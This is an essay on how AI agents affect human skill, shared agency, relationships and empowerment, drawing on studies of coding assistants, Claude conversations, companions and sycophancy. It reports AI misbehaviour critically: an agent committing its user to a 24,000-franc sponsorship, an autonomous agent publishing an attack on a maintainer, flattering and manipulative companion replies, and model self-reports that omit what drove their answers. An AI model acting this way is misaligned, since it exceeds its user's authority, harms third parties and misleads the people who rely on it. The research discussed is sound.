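The evidence is stronger that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks that used a Python library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01). AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

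The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code fails. Developers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, and this is probably how they learned. Scores also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
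| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people sorted themselves into them, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. The quiz was also taken minutes after the task, so it doesn't show whether any of the developers caught up later.

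Coding agents, which change the code themselves, may leave people with even less understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people using agents at first produced more accurate code than people using chatbots, but understood it much less well and were no better at extending it. They still preferred the agents. Among agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so an employer looking only at the finished work couldn't tell who could take over from the agent.

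Some of the harm in short experiments may come from missed practice or lost patience. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had been given AI solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for the others (p = 0.019). People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, but the people without AI had just practised on eleven problems. Some of those who lost the AI may also not have bothered to try, since pay didn't depend on right answers.

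Other trials found no harm, or even a benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which a group that had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam, and another in which AI made no detectable difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice but lowered their later unaided scores. In the same trial, an AI tutor designed to support learning avoided most of the harm. People seem to learn least when they take AI's answer and stop there, which is how most people would use an agent they had asked to get something done.

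### Expertise and success with coding agents

Skill may still matter a great deal to people who use agents. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. It counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as code passing its tests. Novices succeeded by this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, while all other users abandoned 5% to 7%.

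Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not of programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can specify which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge may be nearly as useful as mastery.

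These figures don't prove that expertise caused the success. Models rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which removes some of the other differences between users. Studies of other AI tools also have mixed results on who gains most. In the paper on the data-science hiring test, Iqbal cites some in which beginners gained most, some in which experts did, and some in which AI slowed professionals down.

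If Anthropic's pattern is real, it helps today's accountant, who can direct an agent without learning to code. But she learned what correct accounts look like by doing accounts. If agents take over the reconciliations that junior accountants used to do, her successors may not know how to code or keep books, which would put them in the position of Bainbridge's second generation of operators.

### Losing a skill without losing agency

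Navigators once found their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. Satellite positioning is easier and more accurate, and many people who now cross oceans couldn't use a sextant. Yet a modern captain doesn't seem to have less agency than one in 1850, since she still decides where to go and is more likely to get there.

The same argument applies to many skills that AI agents could replace. If a skill matters only as a means to an end, and something else serves that end as reliably, a person can lose the skill and still do everything she could do before, and perhaps more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9% described work previously beyond their reach. Someone who insisted on keeping every old skill would have little time to use new ones.

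A tool that replaces a human skill has to be reliable. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because of fears that an attack could disable satellite positioning. Not every sailor needs to know how to use a sextant, though, as long as somebody aboard does. The captain can also check a satellite position against radar or the coastline. Losing the skill is therefore fairly harmless if the captain can tell when the tool has failed and somebody can take over in time.

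### Skills that are part of judging

Weighing evidence is harder to give up, because people need it to check whatever replaces it. A captain who can't use a sextant can still check her satellite position against a lighthouse, but Ana needs judgment to check an agent's judgment. If she can no longer judge the case for a care home, she could ask a second agent whether the first was right. She would then have to decide which to believe if they disagreed, or whether their agreement was evidence that they were right.

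Ana needs to be able to tell whom to trust, on what subject, and when to stop, but she doesn't need to be able to assess everything herself. Most patients can't evaluate the evidence for an operation, and they reasonably rely on a surgeon's record, training and willingness to answer questions. Some knowledge of the subject helps her decide whom to trust. If she knows that inspection ratings can be years out of date, she will see why an agent with an excellent record of finding hotels might be worse at finding care homes.

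Knowing what one wants differs from the other skills because it supplies the aim they serve. Even a perfect steward couldn't supply that aim if Ana learns what she wants only by visiting homes. What she wants can also change. Her father's fall may have made her care less about his independence and more about having someone nearby at night. If she no longer visits homes, she could approve one that fits what she wanted last year. The programming trials and colonoscopy studies didn't test this ability, so the case for protecting it rests on its role in setting aims, not on evidence that people are losing it.

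Which other skills matter depends on what happens when the agent fails. Ana can let her knowledge of booking websites fade, because she could relearn it in an afternoon. But if the carers don't arrive, she won't have time to learn about her father's medicines or how to help him out of bed, so she needs to know these things already. She also needs to be able to spot the agent's unreported mistakes, as long as it makes them and she or her father has to live with the results.

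Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people can't always hand over work and keep the ability to check it, since the developers who became better at finding errors had made more errors of their own. The accountant who directs a coding agent shows that people needn't practise every part of the work, but she does need experience of the part she judges. For Ana, that probably means visiting a home or two herself each time, even if the agent has already found a good one.

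## Relationships with AI agents and with other people

Suppose Ana's brother took their father to the doctor and never told her the result. She would resent it, but less so if she learned that their father had asked him not to tell anyone. If her AI agent left the appointment out of its weekly summary, she might be just as annoyed, but she would look for a setting to change.

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of relating to others. In the participant stance, we treat someone as answerable to us. We feel resentment or gratitude depending on what their behaviour shows about their attitude to us, and we expect explanations and sometimes an apology. In the objective stance, we treat them as something "to be managed or handled" (quoted in Bagnoli 2021, *The objective stance and the boundary problem*). Strawson thought we could take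 the objective stance towards almost anyone for a while, for example to escape the strain of being involved, but that someone who took only that stance towards another person could not really reason or quarrel with them.

Reasoning with someone goes both ways. Ana tells her brother why she likes a certain home, he answers that their father would hate the noise, and either of them may change their mind. Later, each can hold the other to what they said. If she asked her agent which of three wordings her brother was least likely to argue with, she would be managing him rather than reasoning with him. But trying three wordings on the agent to see which gets the best list of homes is a sensible way to use a tool.

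People lose their temper with chatbots, and some thank them. Williams (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, argues that such feelings don't belong to the participant stance, because a chatbot can't yet reason with us about moral norms or help to shape them. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, hold that chatbots can give only rote apologies, because a real apology has a moral function that only a certain kind of moral agent can perform. If Ana's brother apologises for keeping quiet and then does it again, she can remind him of his apology. An AI agent may also behave better after apologising, and that may be all she needs, but its apology gives her no new claim on it.

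Williams's standard may be too high. A six-year-old does little to shape anyone's moral norms, yet parents feel hurt by children that age and expect apologies from them, partly to teach them to be answerable. Strawson allowed for halfway cases like this. So we can't rule out that some future AI system will deserve part of the participant stance.

### Acting together or side by side

In an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, two people walking together, unlike strangers who happen to be side by side, share a commitment, so if one turns off without a word, the other can fairly complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that laws everyone makes together have a different status from laws that one person imposes. Similarly, if Ana and her brother choose the home together, he has a share in the decision that he wouldn't have if she only told him about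 it.

Michael Bratman proposed five conditions for this kind of shared activity. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on who should pay when AI agents do harm, applies them to people and their software. The table applies them to Ana, who is moving her father into the home with help from her brother and her agent.

| Condition | Ana and her brother | Ana and her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Yes | Ana may, but whether the agent intends anything is in dispute |
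| Each one's plan relies on what the other will do | Yes, he packs and she hires the van | In effect, since some steps in its record wait for her |
| Each adjusts to the other | Yes | Yes, within the task |
| Each will carry on as long as the other does | Yes | Only until it reaches a limit or someone gives it a new goal |
| Both know all this about each other | Yes | Ana can't be sure what, if anything, it intends |

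Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. They respond, divide up the work and keep working, so people trust them as they would a partner. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A human partner might have made the same mistake, but would probably have understood that the request didn't cover spending that much of his money.

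Ana and her agent could fail Bratman's conditions and still be acting together. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) focuses on small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as two people singing a duet. That excludes an orchestra with a conductor, though its players are obviously doing something together. Ana's relation to her agent is at least as unequal as the players' relation to their conductor. We need an account of acting together that allows for unequal authority and knowledge.

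#### Deferring to someone who knows

In *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), Zhang and Varshney adopt Ben Laurence's account of group action, which extends Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge to groups. During a storm, a sailor hauling on a rope may not know why the ship is turning. He is still acting intentionally as one of the crew, because he can explain his action by what they are doing together and can rely on the captain to know the rest. Laurence calls this "epistemic deferment". For a group to act together, some suitable member must know what the group is doing without having to observe it. The others can defer to that member, as long as the group's purpose explains what each of them does.

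Zhang and Varshney combine this with relational models theory, in which the anthropologist Alan Fiske sorts relationships into four basic kinds, based on rank, exchange, sharing or keeping things even. People move between these kinds, as when a captain gives orders in a storm and asks for ideas in calm weather. People also defer differently in each kind. A sailor defers to a captain because of rank, for example, while business partners defer to each other's expertise.

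Zhang and Varshney argue that AI agents can't take part in any of these. Following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, they hold that people who act together must each be aware that the other is aware of what they are doing. In their view, an AI system isn't conscious, so a person working with one has no "other" to defer to. If Ana can't explain a step the agent took, she can't rely on the agent to know the reason, as the sailor relies on the captain. She has lost some of her practical knowledge and gained nothing in return. Zhang and Varshney worry most about AI that seems like a peer, because people are most likely to mistake it for a real collaborator.

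The conclusion about deferment may be right for now, but the argument relies too heavily on consciousness. The sailor needs a captain who knows what the ship is doing and can say so truthfully. The experiments on self-reports showed that language models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. That is reason enough for Ana not to defer to her agent as the sailor does to his captain, whether or not the agent is conscious. Better self-reports would therefore weaken the case against deferring, though Zhang and Varshney deny this. They also leave open exactly why an AI system can't be an "other", and whether a person needs one to act intentionally. A castaway building a raft seems to act intentionally with nobody to explain it to, although she learned from other people how to give reasons.

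Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, dispute the choice between a partner and a mere tool. They suggest that future language models might fall in between, as junior participants in joint actions. Strasser (2024) adds that the usual conditions for joint action also exclude children and animals, because philosophers have tended to describe ideal cases. A four-year-old who "helps" bake a cake probably doesn't meet all five of Bratman's conditions, but it would be odd to say that her father baked it alone.

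*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) explains the norms of a relationship by the goods they help people achieve, such as avoiding conflict, without addressing what the partner is like inside. This works well for an assistant, whose main purpose is to get things done, but less well for a brother. Software that reminded Ana of her father's birthday, shared the costs and listened to her complaints would do much of what her brother does for her, but unlike him, it wouldn't be losing a father too.

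Ana and her agent are acting together more than two strangers walking along the same pavement, because what each does depends on what the other has done. But if she closes her laptop halfway through, she owes the agent no explanation, and if the agent stops halfway, she can complain only to the firm. So they lack the mutual commitment that Gilbert thinks acting together requires.

### A million and a half conversations

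People tell AI systems about their relationships and ask for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this leaves people less in charge of their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that, in a given situation:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
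2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions, or actions taken on her behalf, don't fit her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or he might see the forest for what it is and value it, but submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express his view because he is short of time.

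The definition is about what happens to a person, so losing a skill or deferring to someone doesn't count as disempowerment in itself. A patient who follows good medical advice isn't disempowered by it. But the first part of the definition is broad enough that Ana was situationally disempowered when her agent relied on the wrong moving date, just as she would have been if a clerk at the home had misread the calendar to her.

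#### How they rated the conversations

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it.

A Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for three kinds of harm. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. The last column below shows how often conversations contained signs that the harm had happened, such as regret.

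| Kind of potential | A severe case | Share rated severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

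These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm mostly became more common as each condition became more severe.

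The topic made a big difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use and doesn't usually involve personal decisions about how to live.

#### Scripts for other people

Action distortion most often took the form of what Sharma and colleagues call complete scripting, and most often concerned personal relationships. In one group of conversations, each 50 to 100 or more messages long, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, chose the emojis, and told users how long to wait before replying. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for more, while the recipients presumably thought they were getting to know the users.

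Some users later regretted sending such messages to partners, relatives and former partners. According to one summary, they said "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They felt the messages weren't their own, which supports the earlier point that delegating certain messages changes them. Users who had come to believe falsely in conspiracies or in someone's secret feelings for them mostly expressed no regret, even though some had ended relationships over these beliefs.

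Claude rarely pushed these users into anything. They usually asked for a verdict or a script, accepted it and asked again. In discussions of right and wrong, the most common pattern was for Claude to judge someone's character, often by calling a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

#### Rising rates and higher approval

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. More people were discussing personal topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual, and the people who left ratings may have changed or become more willing to reveal their troubles. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate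 these explanations.

For all three kinds of harm, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Conversations in which someone had visibly adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings, while those with signs of actual harm to a person's value judgements or actions got far fewer thumbs up. People seem to rate a conversation lower when they notice the harm, and it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

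Companies train models on users' ratings, so training could reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and helps to train a chatbot. They used 360 prompts written to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. This result is less alarming than the thumbs-up figures, but it means that ordinary training may not fix the problem.

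#### What the conversations can't show

The rate of action distortion potential doesn't show whether delegation is harmful, because conversations get a high rating when users hand over value-laden decisions. Someone who left everything to a perfect steward would get the highest rating without being disempowered at all, by the study's own definition. Signs of actual harm are better evidence, but Sharma and colleagues point out that these signs probably miss many cases, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

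The percentages also count conversations, not people. The share of people at risk among those who discuss relationships could be far below 8% if a few people have most of the worrying conversations, or higher if many people have one such conversation in a bad month. The study covers one company's product and doesn't follow users across conversations. It also has no comparison with what the same users would have done after asking a friend, who might also have called the partner a narcissist.

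### Companions, loneliness and dependence

Some people want the AI itself for company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) collects exchanges in which people repeatedly took their troubles to AI companions, which responded with support and affection. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A companion can help someone through a lonely evening but also make it slightly easier not to call anyone the next day.

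*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and a drop in contact with other people accounted for the link. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers did not assign people to use the app, so causation could also run the other way. For example, someone whose friends have moved away will see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to a character more.

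Experiments give less cause for alarm about addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people in a trial don't choose their companion, and those who fall in love with one may be unusual. Commercial apps can also make it harder to leave. The same paper cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as making the user feel guilty. These tactics kept people talking longer.

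Evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies in which companion users were lonelier on average and some became more dependent, and two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Both findings could be true, since a chat may relieve loneliness briefly without giving the user more friends. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer use, by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau and their colleagues, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being.

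A person can also become less lonely and more dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of "satisfied dependents" who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. It also reports that some users of Replika, a companion app, felt intense loss when the company changed or ended their companion. People lose friends too, but a friend who changes has usually had some part in it, and you can ask her what happened. Replika's users, most of them probably without thinking of it that way, had let a company decide whether someone they loved would still be there.

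### Flattering advice

An AI adviser can affect friendships without posing as a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. The researchers compared sycophantic AI, which readily agrees with its users and praises them, with a neutral version of the same model that gave several points of view without taking sides.

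People said that when they needed advice, they valued understanding and reassurance much more from those close to them than from an AI. In the second experiment, though, the flattering AI gave people more of both than the neutral one did, and its practical advice seemed no better or worse. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to have to work slightly harder to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

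The fourth experiment lasted three weeks. People discussed matters such as quarrels, bad habits and career decisions in twelve sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used no AI. By the end, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. They didn't spend less time with other people, but they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the AI. For users of the neutral AI, the difference was 0.56 points.

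A drop of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would grow or fade. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship. But their AI didn't remember earlier sessions. Many commercial products do, which might make people feel even better understood. In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they didn't say its advice was the most useful. So letting people choose a style may not protect them.

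Earlier experiments on quarrels found larger effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues report that people who read flattering advice about a hypothetical conflict were 28% less willing to repair it than those who read advice that didn't flatter. In live chats, the difference was 10%. Flattering advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

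Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related explanation with another 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two findings are compatible. If the agent tells Ana she was right to book the home without asking her brother, she may see no need to ring him, even if she thinks no worse of him.

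### Help with other people

The same technology can make people better at dealing with one another. Ana has been putting off telling her brother about the fall because she expects him to blame her. She could ask the agent to play him at his angriest and try out what to say. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues tested a system called Rehearsal, in which people argued with a simulated opponent and got feedback. Afterwards, 40 participants had a real dispute with a trained actor, without AI. Compared with people who had only studied the same material, those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive tactics and twice as many cooperative ones. Arguing with an actor is different from talking to a brother, but Ana would at least have said the difficult part once. She would also still have to make the call herself, so rehearsing would build a skill she wouldn't need if the agent gave her a finished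 script.

Rehearsal does carry a risk. Ana's agent knows her brother only from her descriptions and his messages, so its imitation may be angrier or more reasonable than he is. If she arrives with an answer ready for everything the imitation said, she may listen less to what he actually says and end up managing him.

Ana's father could benefit more than she does. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) describes interviews with 34 users, operators and developers of a system that eased loneliness. People who use such a service may have little other company, so it might be better to compare it with an afternoon of television than with an ideal friend. We should also ask whether the service leads to more human contact or replaces it. Unlike a television, it could notice that Ana's father hasn't mentioned anyone for a week and suggest he ring his old neighbour.

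AI can also help people support each other. In a randomised trial described in the same paper, 300 volunteers on a peer support platform wrote to people in distress, and AI help raised the empathy in their conversations by 19.6%. The people in distress still had a human who had chosen to answer them. This seems to avoid most of the objections to AI companions, provided the volunteers think about the suggestions and don't just paste them in.

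Cheng and colleagues found that advice that doesn't flatter more often brings up the other person's side, which suggests another use for the agent. Ana could ask it to explain her brother's anger from his point of view. It might point out that he learned of the move from a message that also gave the date. This explanation would be a guess about someone the agent has never met, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude most often risked giving a distorted picture of other people's thoughts and feelings. Ana can use the guess to find a question to ask her brother, but treating it as his answer would be harmful.

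### People who never chose the AI

Ana's brother has no AI agent and never agreed to deal with hers. Suppose she has already booked the room when she sends him the message her agent drafted about their father, without changing a word. It ends with "I'd really value your thoughts", but she isn't expecting a reply. He spends an evening writing down what he thinks, including that their father has always hated the town where the home is.

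He has every reason to resent Ana for this rather than the software, because she sent the message in her own name. Anyone who sends a message is answerable for it, whoever wrote it. She harmed him by inviting him to reason with her when there was nothing left to decide. Ana may also have been situationally disempowered, but that is a separate harm. A study of her conversation with the agent would probably have missed the harm to him, because his wasted evening isn't in the transcript.

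If Ana's brother finds out that software wrote the line, he may begin to doubt her other messages, including the kind one she sent after their last quarrel. Experiments suggest that this reaction is common. In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found that people chatting online seemed more cooperative to their partners when they used suggested replies, but that people thought less of partners they suspected of using them. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages written by AI could make people feel heard, but less so when labeled as AI. Ana therefore has a reason to hide the agent's help, but hiding it would make things worse if her brother found out.

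Some third parties have no relationship with the user. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to submit code and write blog posts, and hadn't read this one before it went out. The maintainer would naturally feel resentment, but the agent is a poor target for it, and he may not know who the operator is. He can't settle the matter as people usually do, by getting the author to defend the attack or take it back.

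Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher who studies trust, fears that experiences like these will affect how people treat one another. At the Montreal symposium, Facal reports, he used Strawson's two stances to describe "agentic distrust", a tendency to suspect that the other party in a conversation isn't a genuine agent. Language models can now converse fluently and sociably, so people often can't tell whether they are talking to one. Someone who suspects they are talking to a machine drops the participant stance and starts to manage or ignore the other party, and so may treat a person who deserved an answer as a thing.

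This is only a prediction, and distrust is sometimes right. An old man who treats every friendly stranger online as accountable may lose his savings to software run by fraudsters. People who know each other can also check, as Ana's brother can by phoning her. The worry is more serious for people who have only text to go on and little power over whoever reads it.

Ana's father might be one of them. Suppose he writes to the care company about the morning nobody came, in the long, polite sentences he learned at school. The company now gets hundreds of complaints written by customers' agents, and a clerk mistakes his for one of these and sends a standard reply. The mistake does the clerk almost no harm, but Ana's father will have to prove that he is a person before anyone explains why he had lain on the floor until evening.

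## Building AI agents that preserve human agency

Many of the harms that AI agents do begin with a fault, such as an out-of-date record, a hidden aim or a habit of flattery. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even an agent without faults, which always did what its user intended, would slowly deplete her agency, because it would also influence what she came to intend.

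### Why serving intentions may not be enough

The argument doesn't need an AI system that lies or seeks power. It needs only a very capable one that is "intent-aligned", meaning that it does what people want it to do:

1. Biology, upbringing and surroundings shape what people want, and a system they consult every day becomes part of their surroundings.
2. An intent-aligned system ranks actions by how well they satisfy people's present intentions. It gives no special protection to the goals they might want to pursue later.
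3. Some goals are easier to satisfy than others, so the system gradually favours those, and the harder ones drop out.
4. People don't notice, because they can go on feeling in control after they have lost control.
5. So people end up with few options, although the system did what they intended at every step.

Suppose Ana tends to say yes quickly when a home is near her brother. The agent learns to list nearby places first, and does the same when she looks for a physiotherapist and a day centre. After a year, distance is the first thing she thinks of. When she asks for "somewhere good", she means somewhere near, and the agent correctly interprets her request that way.

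Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally valuable in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random, while an AI system that knows these values perfectly suggests the best action and slightly raises that action's value. In one version, the AI's influence was 1/200 as strong as the random drift, but the simulated person still settled on a single action over 10,000 steps.

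This shows that a weak push in a steady direction can outweigh much stronger random changes, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't show that real assistants push this way, because the simulation's rules already make each suggestion raise the value of what it suggests. Real people also get bored. And the simulated person earned far more reward with the AI than without it, which is a good outcome if only reward matters. The best reason to object is that the world may change, and a person with one option left is in trouble if that option disappears.

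When one of the authors summarised the paper online, a commenter objected that wanting to have choices is a human value, so an AI system that had learned what people value would protect their choices, and agency wouldn't need separate treatment. The reply was that human values are flexible, so a system that weighs agency against everything else can trade it away a little at a time. The authors want the system to work out each action's effect on agency separately from reward, with a penalty for any action that removes a goal a person could otherwise pursue. That would make it harder to trade agency away gradually, but someone would still have to decide which goals count and how large the penalty should be.

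The claim that intent-aligned systems are "guaranteed" to reduce agency goes well beyond what the premises support. Another commenter pointed out that cities, religions and mass media also deplete agency, yet people have kept a good deal of it. Unlike a newspaper, an AI agent adapts to one person all day, and its user may not resist, since Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for potentially disempowering conversations. The risk is real, but whether and how fast agency shrinks depends on the agent's design.

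The supporting argument from Mitelut and colleagues, that people lose power as their choices become more predictable, seems wrong. Ana's brother can predict that she will visit on Sunday without taking anything away from her, but she would lose power if someone used the prediction to book her Sunday before she could.

### Empowerment in bits

To protect agency separately, engineers need a way to measure it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which is the largest possible mutual information between the actions someone could take and the states that follow. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

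```
empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)
I(A; S′ | s)   = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)
```

Here s is the present situation, A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the situation afterwards, and H is uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the available action sequences, so empowerment depends on what a person could do, however unlikely she is to do it.

Suppose Ana's father now uses a wheelchair in the care home. If each sequence of moves has a certain result, the last term is zero, and his empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes he can bring about:

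| Situation | Outcomes he can bring about | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| He can reach four rooms | 4 | 2 bits |
| A robot opens a heavy door, and he can reach eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| The robot wheels him to one room and leaves him stuck there | 1 | 0 bits |

He scores 0 bits in the last case even if it is the room he wanted. The outcomes also have to depend on which button he presses. If a faulty chair took him to one of eight rooms at random whatever he pressed, his empowerment would again be 0, because knowing which button he had pressed would not reduce the 3 bits of uncertainty about where he would end up.

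Empowerment therefore measures something that a score based only on results would miss, but it doesn't measure authorship. A woman who lets a perfect steward run her life for twenty years still has high empowerment if she could dismiss it tomorrow, because many options remain open to her.

### Assistants trained to keep options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to test the idea on real users. Most assistive robots try to infer what a person wants and then help with that, which goes badly when they guess wrong. Du and colleagues instead added a bonus to the reward that trains the assistant:

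```
reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment
```

The first experiment simulated a person trapped in the centre of a grid by four heavy blocks. An assistant that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when it had two possible goals to choose from and one was right. When the true goal wasn't on its list, it succeeded 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block where the person was trying to go. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time without a list of goals, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against about 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant at its best.

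Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a hard computer game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that couldn't see the flags adjusted their controls. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and gave the copilot a bonus based on how much the flights' end points varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus (p < 0.0001). They also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

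When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, and landing removes those options. People generally want options so they can eventually take one, but an assistant that maximises only empowerment isn't rewarded for letting them do so.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later while the assistant is helping. This measure is easier to compute, but it depends on the person's habits. If Ana's father goes to the garden after every lunch, his effective empowerment at that moment is zero, however many doors are open, because his choice is completely predictable.

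#### An assistant that stops early

These assistants worked in simple grids and games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) brought the idea to language models with a method called Empower. In the paper's example, a coding assistant writes a long block of mostly useful code but makes one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and undo. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

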